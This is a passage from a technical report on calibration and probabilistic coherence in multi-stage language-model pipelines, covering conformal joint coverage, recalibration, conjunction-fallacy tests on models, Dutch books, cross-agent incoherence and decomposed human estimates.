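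The last row is the most ambitious test because GAIA's open-ended assistant tasks are unlike most of the training questions. The pooled calibrator had the lowest ECE there, but its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from always giving 50% confidence.

### A guarantee for every stage at once

Conformal prediction instead fixes the acceptable error rate first, then makes the answers vague enough to meet it. For a single premise, it scores past cases with known answers by how implausible the model rated the true answer, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave it. With 99 past cases and a 10% error allowance, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new case, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. This set will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

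If the threshold is 0.7, a premise with "yes" at 95% and "no" at 5% keeps only "yes", because "no" has a score of 0.95, which is above the threshold. A premise with "yes" at 60% keeps both answers, because their scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the pipeline has to leave it undecided.

Joint coverage means that the sets for all the premises contain the true answers. Giving each of the five grant premises a 10% error allowance doesn't ensure 90% joint coverage. The Bonferroni correction, the traditional remedy, divides the 10% among the premises, so each gets 2%. The chance that at least one set misses the truth is then at most 5 × 2%, or 10%, by the same addition of doubts as in Adams's theorem.

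| Error allowed per premise | All five sets right at worst | If misses are independent | If all misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 2% | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |

Dividing the allowance makes the sets only slightly larger than they need to be when misses are independent, but the excess is greater when misses tend to coincide, as with a shared register. The division can also be uneven, such as 6% for a hard premise and 1% for each of the other four. Smaller allowances need more data. A 10% allowance requires at least 9 past cases, and a 2% allowance requires at least 49.

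*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids dividing the allowance. It keeps only the worst stage score from each past run and sets one threshold on these worst scores. With 99 past grant applications, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 worst scores. If the worst of a new application's five scores is below the threshold, the other four are too, so a 90% guarantee for the worst score covers all five premises. The past runs already include any overlap between errors, so nobody has to estimate it.

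Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and assigns each a type. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration sentences, he reports joint coverage of 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for an equal division and 86.5% for stages calibrated separately at 90%. All three methods produced sets of the same average size.

Kotte calculated the scores behind these figures from the labels the models predicted, not the true ones, so a stage that confidently chose the wrong label would count as covered. In this experiment, "coverage" means that every stage was confident enough, not that the pipeline's answers were right. A guarantee about truth would need the correct answer for every premise in every calibration run.

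The guarantee itself seems to have failed in places. With an 80% target, Kotte's method covered only 76.6%, and an uneven division that should have guaranteed 90% covered 83.4%. The guarantee applies only if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The calibration and test sentences were probably not fully comparable, although both came from the same collection of news text. In a check on the first stage, coverage was 86% on the original test sentences but averaged 90% when he pooled them with the calibration sentences and reshuffled.

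A grant pipeline would lose exchangeability whenever the register changed its format, the provider updated the model or a new kind of firm started applying. This would not show in the output, so the office would have to keep checking some applications by hand and comparing the results with the target.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold overall while failing for the cases that matter. For the 20% of sentences where the first stage was least confident, joint coverage was 82%. Suppose the grant pipeline handles 100 applications with exactly 90% joint coverage and returns a plain "yes" to all five conditions for 40 of them. If all ten misses fall among those 40, only 30 of the 40 firms qualify. An applicant who reads "90% guaranteed" next to a "yes" would then have a 75% chance of qualifying.

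### What recalibration can't repair

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the share of past answers at that confidence that were right. Isotonic regression does this without reversing the order of any two answers. If answers with 60% confidence were right 50% of the time, and an equal number with 90% confidence were right only 30% of the time, isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns 40% to both.

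When Lin and colleagues applied this correction to Qwen's forecasts on HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the AUROC stayed at 0.59. The correction also barely changed the overconfidence late in the runs, because a single rule for all steps corrects only the average error.

Llama's forecasts in the simulated household are a more extreme case. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.65 to below 0.001, but the recalibrated forecasts were no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones (AUROC 0.50). Llama had been more confident in its failures than in its successes, and isotonic regression can't reverse the order of forecasts, so it made them nearly the same for every step of every run. That forecast was about 11%, the share of all steps that belonged to successful runs, and the Brier score was the same as for a constant 11% forecast.

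By contrast, the calibrator trained on exam questions ranked answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that test, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. This is probably because it was fitted to the success rate of a much easier test. Changing only the constant b in its formula would move all its probabilities up or down without changing their order, and a few labelled runs might be enough to estimate the new value.

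A poor ranking is harder to fix, because fixing it requires information the confidence figures don't contain. For the grant pipeline, that could be a second register, or a note that one search failed three times before it found the firm. In the household tasks, even the number of steps taken so far ranked the runs better than the agents' own forecasts did.

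## Do language models judge conjunctions coherently?

A conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. When a pipeline's last call states its own confidence in the conclusion, that number should at least obey this conjunction rule. People often break the rule, and psychologists' explanations for this predict different mistakes in language models.

### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% chose it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

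Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by representativeness, or how well Linda resembles each description, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. A language model might learn this habit from human writing. If so, it should overrate conjunctions when the added detail fits the story, even if the conjunction and its component appear in separate questions.

Another explanation is that people take "bank teller", when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist", to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Under that reading, choosing the conjunction may be correct. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still chose the conjunction, so this reading explains only some of the answers. If it also affects a model's answers, the model should do better when the options are presented one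 at a time.

The third explanation is noisy sampling, in which people estimate a probability by bringing a few cases to mind and counting. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a version called the Bayesian Sampler. It combines N sampled cases with a prior that pulls every judgment towards 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

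(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With ten samples and a β of 1, underlying probabilities of 10% for A and 8% for "A and B" produce average judgments of 16.7% and 15%, which are in the right order. But single judgments vary by about 8 points around those averages, so the order will often be reversed. If someone draws only four samples for "A and B", its average judgment rises to 22%, higher than the average for A. A language model that works this way should make mistakes when asked about the two events separately, especially when their probabilities are close. Averaging repeated answers would remove the scatter but not the pull towards 50%.

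### Early tests on models

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the separate answers into sums that must equal zero, for example

Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) − Pr(A or B) = 0.

The Bayesian Sampler predicts an average of β/(N + 2β) here, or 0.083 with the numbers above, because the prior raises two of the added terms but only one subtracted term. The models' sums, like people's, moved further from zero when more terms were added than subtracted. Larger models' sums were closer to zero. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler but acknowledge that a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples, also fits the answers.

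A model can violate the conjunction rule even when Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) − Pr(A or B) is zero. For example, if it gives 20% to A, 60% to B, 30% to both and 50% to at least one, the sum is zero, but the model has rated "both" as more probable than A.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks to test forecasts of real events. They asked the model each question separately and counted a failure when its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed four of the checks. Each cell gives the result for questions from forecasting sites, then for questions based on news articles. The last column shows the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency and the Brier score.

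| What the answers must satisfy | o1-mini fails | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" lies within the Fréchet bounds | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| The same chain rule for three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |

The chain-rule checks are harder to pass than the Fréchet bounds because they require an exact value. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the first check and the last but fails the chain rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be why the chain-rule checks correlated more closely with accuracy. Part of the correlation reflects that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

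Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make related answers more consistent on chosen checks. The forecasts then did better on those checks, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

### Familiar puzzles and new ones

By 2024, large models were doing well on the classic puzzles. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions on which people typically form mistaken beliefs, including one on the conjunction fallacy. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of them, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so on all ten.

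Newer models rarely break the conjunction rule, even on less famous examples. In an English test in *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The test had only ten sets of events. The rates are all multiples of 5%, so Mistral's 10% may be two failures in twenty comparisons.

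The same models did much worse on other rules. Cho and Koshiyama asked for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers added up to about 95% on average for Opus, 92% for Sonnet and 112% for Mistral Large. When the evidence for an outcome became stronger or weaker in steps, all five models moved their estimates the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy because it allows a wide range of answers. If a model gives A a probability of 60%, any probability from 0% to 60% for "A and B" satisfies the rule.

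A good result on a famous puzzle can also be misleading. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on such a puzzle. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the original version but wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version, where its confidence averaged above 94%.

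Jev may have memorized the original. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) provide some support for this kind of explanation. They tested eight models on probability problems, and performance fell by more than 20% when they disguised well-known puzzles.

But the Jev results don't establish memorization, as Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge. The 1,000 responses are repeats of two puzzles, each with the options in two orders, so they amount to one comparison. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev got 54% of its responses to them wrong. It was always right on eleven of the scenarios, which it is very unlikely to have memorized, and always wrong on nine. It also solved adapted versions of three other trick questions every time. Jev was right more often when the conjunction was the second option (52%) than when it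 was the first (40%), and on two scenarios, changing the order took it from always wrong to always right.

The scenarios differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility of the added detail, so it's hard to tell which difference caused the failures. A better test of memorization would compare the original with many equally hard rewrites. Whatever the cause, Jev's perfect score on the original would have been a very poor predictor of its performance on the edited version.

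### Two statements in one prompt, or in two

The Linda problem presents both statements together, so a model that has learned the conjunction rule can identify that one statement contains the other and choose accordingly. In the grant pipeline, separate calls estimate the chance that the firm is small enough, the chance that it has no tax debt, and the chance that it qualifies. Each call can run without the others' estimates, and in that case the model can't check them against the conjunction rule, even if it has learned it.

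Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how much this matters. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, either in separate chats or in one. The answers had to satisfy three rules:

- Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.
- The probabilities of exclusive outcomes that cover every case sum to 1.
- An event is at most as probable as any event it implies.

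The last of these covers the conjunction rule. In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. Within one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't draw on one lasting set of beliefs across separate conversations.

A language model may have no single set of beliefs to draw on. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a model has no single probability for an answer. For instance, the option whose first token it rates most probable may differ from the answer it would write.

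Filbry and colleagues counted violations, which doesn't show how large they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured their size by treating the stated probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. They gave models a stock's recent returns and asked about the next day's return, with each question in its own session. In one example, a model gave 40.0% to a small fall and 38.3% to a small rise, which sum to 78.3%, but gave 81.7% to one or the other. Someone who buys a third of a bet on each of the first two, and sells a third of a bet on the last, is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

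This profit equals the smallest limit on how far each answer may move that still allows the answers to be made coherent. In the example, moving all three probabilities by 1.1 points is enough. Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), although the Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the relevant stock prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

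Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions included conjunctions, such as two stocks both rising on the same day. Short irrelevant notes, such as one saying the user had drunk coffee that morning, could also increase its incoherence, sometimes about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one query nearly eliminated the incoherence. 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats, so noisy sampling in its simplest form wasn't the main cause of the model's mistakes.

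### Comparing the whole with its parts

The conjunction rule sets only an upper limit on the probability that two claims are both true, but conditional probabilities determine the exact value. Suppose one call gives a 90% probability that the firm is small enough, and another gives a 90% probability that it has no tax debt if it is small enough. By the chain rule, the probability of both is 81%. If a third call estimates the probability of both at 88%, the three answers are inconsistent, even though they satisfy the conjunction rule because 88% is less than 90%.

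Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models for gaps of this kind. Each item contained a short set of records, such as reports from several news sources with their track records. One call asked for the probability of a target statement X. Other calls asked for the probability of each state z of some hidden fact, and for the probability of X given each state. The answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

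Pr(X) = Σ Pr(z) × Pr(X given z).

In one group of items, X was a conjunction of several claims, and the hidden fact was often whether one of those claims was true. If that claim is false, X is false too, so the sum reduces to the chain rule. In one item, the claim had a probability of 0.487 and X had a probability of 0.939 if the claim was true. Multiplying the two gives 0.46 for X.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. In the example above, 88% has log-odds of 1.99 and 81% has 1.45, so the gap is 0.54.

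A gap can appear because the model's answers change with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however the question is worded. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Gaps of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 for an item average zero, which suggests noise, whereas three gaps of about 0.6 mean the incoherence persists across wordings. An average over three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, so he subtracted that before estimating the typical size of the persistent part.

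| Model | Mean gap | Mean gap in percentage points | Rewording noise | Lasting incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

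Lasting incoherence is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though GPT's is small. For the other three, the data are compatible with none. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but GLM's comes mostly from wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Its figure for lasting incoherence is larger than its mean gap because squaring the gaps gives those few items more weight.

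Opus and GPT are therefore coherent to within 2 percentage points on average, but averaging over all items obscures how much conjunctions matter. When the records gave every probability as a number, every model calculated the simplest items nearly perfectly. When the records described probabilities only in words such as "usually", and X was a conjunction, the mean gap was 0.16 for GPT, 0.23 for Opus, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. The grant pipeline is closer to these items than to the numerical ones, because company records seldom give probabilities as numbers.

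Not all the models tended to overrate conjunctions. On the conjunction items with probabilities in words, DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 higher than its calculated ones, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower. Haiku's were 0.22 higher on the items with stated probabilities. Representativeness might explain direct answers that are too high, but it can't explain Gemini's. In most models, the lasting gaps were also positive on some items and negative on others, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them.

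Longer reasoning didn't help either. GPT and Opus used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used almost 17,000. Those models differ in many other ways, but Potash also compared different wordings of the same question given to the same model. The wording that led to more reasoning didn't make the gaps smaller or larger.

### Incoherence as a warning sign

Larger gaps went with larger errors. Potash's items have known true probabilities, so he could measure the error in each model's direct answer. Within every model, the rank correlation between gap and error was between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as where it was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. For the same reason, the gap is a useful warning of error, and like other coherence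 tests, it can be used without an answer key.

You can't tell from the gap which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. An office would need past cases with known outcomes to learn which answer tends to be more accurate for its own model. As with any coherence test, a good result doesn't prove that the answers are accurate.

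Putting all the questions into one call would remove most of the gaps, but the model might just adjust its numbers until they agree. Paleka and colleagues' experiment suggests that forcing answers to agree doesn't reliably make them more accurate. The errors would then remain, without the gaps that could have alerted the office to them. The office could instead ask for the parts and the whole in separate calls first, and send the applications with the largest gaps to a person.

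## Can agents that are each coherent produce an incoherent joint answer?

Suppose a pipeline has to forecast which kind of company will be the largest American AI startup to go public in 2026. There are four possible outcomes (an infrastructure company, a model developer, an application company or something else), and a different specialist model estimates the probability of each. The estimates are 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%. Exactly one outcome will happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they total 250%.

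In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) got these numbers by asking a model about each outcome in a separate yes-or-no question, without telling it that the question was one of four. Each estimate is coherent by itself, since one event can have any probability from 0% to 100%. The contradiction appears only when the pipeline combines the estimates.

Kotawala also describes the four estimates as well calibrated, which is doubtful. The example is the worst of 100 such groups, and the total exceeded 100% in 88 of them. As with Jev's labels, the estimates can't all be calibrated if their totals are too high on average.

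### The distance to the nearest coherent numbers

A list of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over everything that might happen could produce all of them. Let M be the set of all coherent lists for a group of m questions. For the four startup outcomes, M contains every list of four numbers that are at least 0 and sum to 1. Kotawala's residual is the distance from the assembled list p to the nearest list r in M:

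ε = min √((p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₘ − rₘ)²).

Kotawala adjusts each model's own answers to be coherent with one another before calculating ε, so ε measures only the conflict between models. Replacing p with the nearest coherent list is called projection. In the startup example, projection removes the excess of 1.5 by lowering each of the four estimates by 0.375. The residual is √(4 × 0.375²), or 0.75.

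Suppose one agent gives A a probability of 0.5, another gives B 0.6, and a third gives "A and B" 0.7. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability of "A and B" must lie between 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.1 and 0.5, so the third agent's number is 0.2 above the upper limit.

The smallest change that satisfies the conjunction rule is to raise A from 0.5 to 0.6, lower "A and B" from 0.7 to 0.6, and leave B at 0.6. The nearest coherent list is therefore 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the residual is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Lowering "A and B" to 0.5 would also make the numbers coherent, but the change would be larger.

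The repaired numbers give A, B and "A and B" the same probability, which means that A never happens without B, or B without A. If A is "the firm has fewer than 250 employees" and B is "the firm has no tax debt", the numbers imply that small firms never have tax debt and larger firms always do, which none of the agents gave any reason to believe.

The repair also depends on how one measures distance. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares the squared distance used here with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. For exclusive outcomes that cover every case, the squared distance changes every number by the same amount (unless that would make one negative), while the divergence multiplies every number by the same factor. Applied to the startup estimates, the two methods give:

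| Original estimate | After subtracting 0.375 | After dividing by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.156 |
| 0.73 | 0.355 | 0.292 |
| 0.67 | 0.295 | 0.268 |
| 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.284 |

Both repairs are coherent, but they disagree by a factor of ten about the first outcome. Coherence alone can't decide between them.

### When coherent parts are enough

Kotawala's main theorem covers pipelines in which each question belongs to one agent and the system simply collects the answers. Coherent agents are certain to produce a coherent joint answer only if the rules of probability allow every combination of individually coherent answers. If the rules exclude even one combination, the agents might give it. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

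The grant pipeline's five premises pass this test. Any combination of them can hold or fail, so five separate calls can't contradict one another, even if their probabilities are wrong. A sixth call that estimates confidence in the conclusion can conflict with the other five, because its estimate must fall within the Fréchet bounds set by their probabilities. Multiplying the five probabilities always gives a number within those bounds, so the pipeline's 59% is coherent even when a shared register entry makes the true figure 82%.

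Averaging also avoids the problem, because if every agent answers every question coherently, the average of their answers is coherent too. With four agents, however, this takes four times as many calls.

### Betting against a pipeline

The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities allow a Dutch book. If the startup pipeline buys bets that pay $1 at its stated probabilities, someone can sell it all four for $2.50 and pay out only $1, whatever happens. In the conjunction example, they can sell the pipeline a bet on "A and B" for 70 cents and buy a bet on A from it for 50 cents. Whenever they pay out on "A and B", they collect on A, so they keep at least 20 cents.

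Kotawala proves that this sure profit is at most √m × ε for the kinds of rules in the experiments. The startup example reaches this limit, since √4 × 0.75 = 1.5. For the conjunction, the limit is about 0.24, slightly above the actual profit of 0.20.

No single agent here has agreed to a sure loss, so it isn't obvious that any of them is irrational. *On rereading Savage* (2021) discusses a similar case that Ryder described in 1981. If John gives an event a 60% chance and Patrick gives it 40%, Alice can buy a bet that pays $100 if the event happens from Patrick for $40, sell it to John for $60, and keep $20 whatever happens. John and Patrick are each coherent, but if they are in regular contact and share their finances, it is reasonable to call them incoherent as a pair. A pipeline fits this description well because one owner bears all its losses.

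The Dutch book argument needs a link between beliefs and bets. Even with that link, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it leaves open what kind of problem a sure loss is. The link can fail in groups, as Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) argue in *Bets on hats*. They study a puzzle in which a group of rational agents with common goals but different information seems open to a sure loss. They conclude that the argument for this loss is flawed, because people may bet strategically, so their bets needn't match their beliefs.

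Most pipelines never place bets, so for a grant office the more likely harm is that two people act on contradictory parts of the same output. One reads that the firm has a 70% chance of meeting both conditions and approves the application, while a colleague reads that it has a 50% chance of being small enough and asks for the payroll.

### How often mixed answers conflict

Kotawala tested 469 groups of related forecasting questions. Most came from Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests, and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the questions. Kotawala made each model's answers within a group coherent, then randomly selected which model's answer to keep for each question. Repeating the random selection four times per group gave 1,876 assembled groups. The residuals in the table come from smaller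 samples, and the last column uses four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models.

| What the answers must satisfy | Groups incoherent | Mean residual, four models | Mean residual, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive outcomes sum to 1 | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| "A or B" lies within its bounds | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
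| "A and B" lies within its bounds | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

Conjunctions were the least affected, as expected, since their rule allows a range of values. The percentages count even tiny conflicts, and two models' answers for an event and its negation will almost never sum to exactly 1. In about a quarter of cases, the draw picks the same model for both, which rules out a conflict. The highest possible figure is therefore about 75%, and the 66% is close to it. Among the groups with known outcomes, half had a residual of 0.004 or less.

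Stronger models had smaller conflicts but not fewer. Kotawala repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off), DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, but only on the groups of exclusive outcomes, so there is no such result for conjunctions. 98% of the groups were incoherent, while the mean residual fell from 0.118 on the full set to 0.072. About a quarter still had a residual above 0.1.

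To measure the effect of the conflicts, Kotawala imagined a bettor who divides a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the pipeline's probabilities. On 1,770 assembled groups with known outcomes, first projecting the probabilities to make them coherent raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to a payoff about 12% higher. With two betting rules that themselves make the probabilities coherent, the gain was only 0.006, and the data are compatible with no gain.

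Even the larger figure partly reflects how the estimates were made coherent, not just the harm from incoherence. A bettor who divides a stake in proportion to the four startup estimates puts 15.6% of it on the first outcome, the same share as if the estimates had first been divided by their total. So for exclusive outcomes, where the gain was concentrated, the comparison is between two coherent repairs, and subtracting happened to do better than dividing.

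### Asking the models to fix it

Kotawala also tried three remedies that rely on the models themselves, using groups of exclusive outcomes.

| Remedy | Groups | Mean residual before | Mean residual after | Groups made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist searches the web | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 20 |
| Each prompt describes the whole set of outcomes | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 5 |
| A final model call reconciles the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 7 |

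Search reduced coherence most on a question about the world's population in mid-2027. Every specialist found recent estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave its own range a probability of about 70%, so the probabilities added up to 222%. Better evidence about one outcome doesn't help much if the specialist doesn't know the alternatives.

In a separate comparison on 100 groups, listing the other outcomes for the specialists cut the mean residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an instruction that their probabilities had to sum to 1 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.081, and that difference could be due to chance.

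Kotawala counts all three remedies as failures because none removed the conflict completely, and each made some groups worse. That standard seems harsh for the final model call, which removed 87% of the average residual. Projection removed all of it without another model call, but Kotawala supplied the rules connecting the questions, which the models had to infer from the text. Models that could query the specialists repeatedly before submitting final probabilities also did well. With GPT-5.5 in this role, no conflicts remained in 200 trials, but this took six to seven times as many specialist calls.

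### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Removing a conflict between forecasts doesn't show which one was wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse.

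Even then, the sum of squared errors falls, from 0.04 before projection to 0.025 after it. Kotawala proves that this sum always falls by at least ε² when the true probabilities obey the rules used for the repair. But the guarantee applies only to the total, so the one forecast a user cares about can still get worse.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to consider the reasons for each forecast. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions: its negation, a full set of alternatives where possible, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller Qwen model then read all the forecasts in the group, along with the reasoning behind them, and revised each one. Its training penalized inaccurate forecasts, inconsistent forecasts and large changes from the original forecasts.

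On 1,587 test questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The table compares it with other methods. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
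| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Given the questions, the numbers and the rules but not the earlier reasoning, GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Without the reasoning, the trained model also lost most of its accuracy gain, though it stayed nearly as consistent.

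Consistency seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The trained model was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency. The Brier score still improved by 8.9% when the model read ten forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related questions. Most of the gain probably came from learning from known outcomes how to weigh the reasons for a forecast.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test conjunctions of separate events. Their rule for nested events would keep the probability of "A and B" from exceeding that of A, but it wouldn't enforce the lower Fréchet bound or determine the probability of B given A. The grant pipeline needs that conditional probability, and its premises may rest on quite different evidence.

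### Coherence repaired, calibration not

In the earlier example, the agents gave A 0.5, B 0.6 and "A and B" 0.7. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, projection reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.16 to 0.10, as the theorem guarantees. But it also moves A away from its correct value and leaves "A and B" at 0.6, twice its true probability. If the third agent had given 0.5, the three probabilities would have been coherent, and projection would have changed nothing.

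In Kotawala's data on forecasts from single models, projection cut the calibration penalty in the Brier score from 0.036 to 0.023. Platt scaling, a recalibration method that fits a simple curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, cut it to 0.0004. The full Brier score fell from 0.228 to 0.212 with projection, to 0.185 with Platt scaling, and to 0.182 with both.

Projection needs only the rules that connect the questions, so a grant office could use it on its first day. Platt scaling needs past answers that someone has checked, but on these figures its improvement was nearly three times as large.

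Projection also depends on the rules being right. For "A or B" questions, it made the Brier score slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Kotawala attributes the worse score to a few groups in which the recorded outcomes broke the rule. If a pipeline misunderstood how its subquestions fit together, projection would likewise change correct answers to fit the misunderstanding.

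## When does breaking a problem into parts improve human estimates?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether splitting a question helps people estimate the answer. They ask one group for a direct estimate, made without first estimating the parts, and give another group the same question in parts. A decomposed estimate is then calculated from the second group's estimates of the parts. Making forecasts coherent after the fact doesn't show whether splitting the question helped.

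### Polaroid film and postcards

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs used per Polaroid owner, and the share of packs that were colour.

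A student might start with 200 million people in families of four, which makes 50 million families. If 80% of them own cameras and a quarter of those own Polaroids, there are 10 million owners. If each owner uses six packs of film and 80% of the packs are colour, they use 48 million colour packs. The true figure was 51 million.

Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1, and an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of five has a ratio of 5. The table shows the median error ratios for direct and decomposed estimates in three groups of students.

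| Question | True value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | not asked | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3 / 2.2 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid film | 51 million | 21.1 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 7.0 | 5.1 / 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 103.2 / 2.1 | 18.0 / 7.4 | 9.0 / 5.7 |
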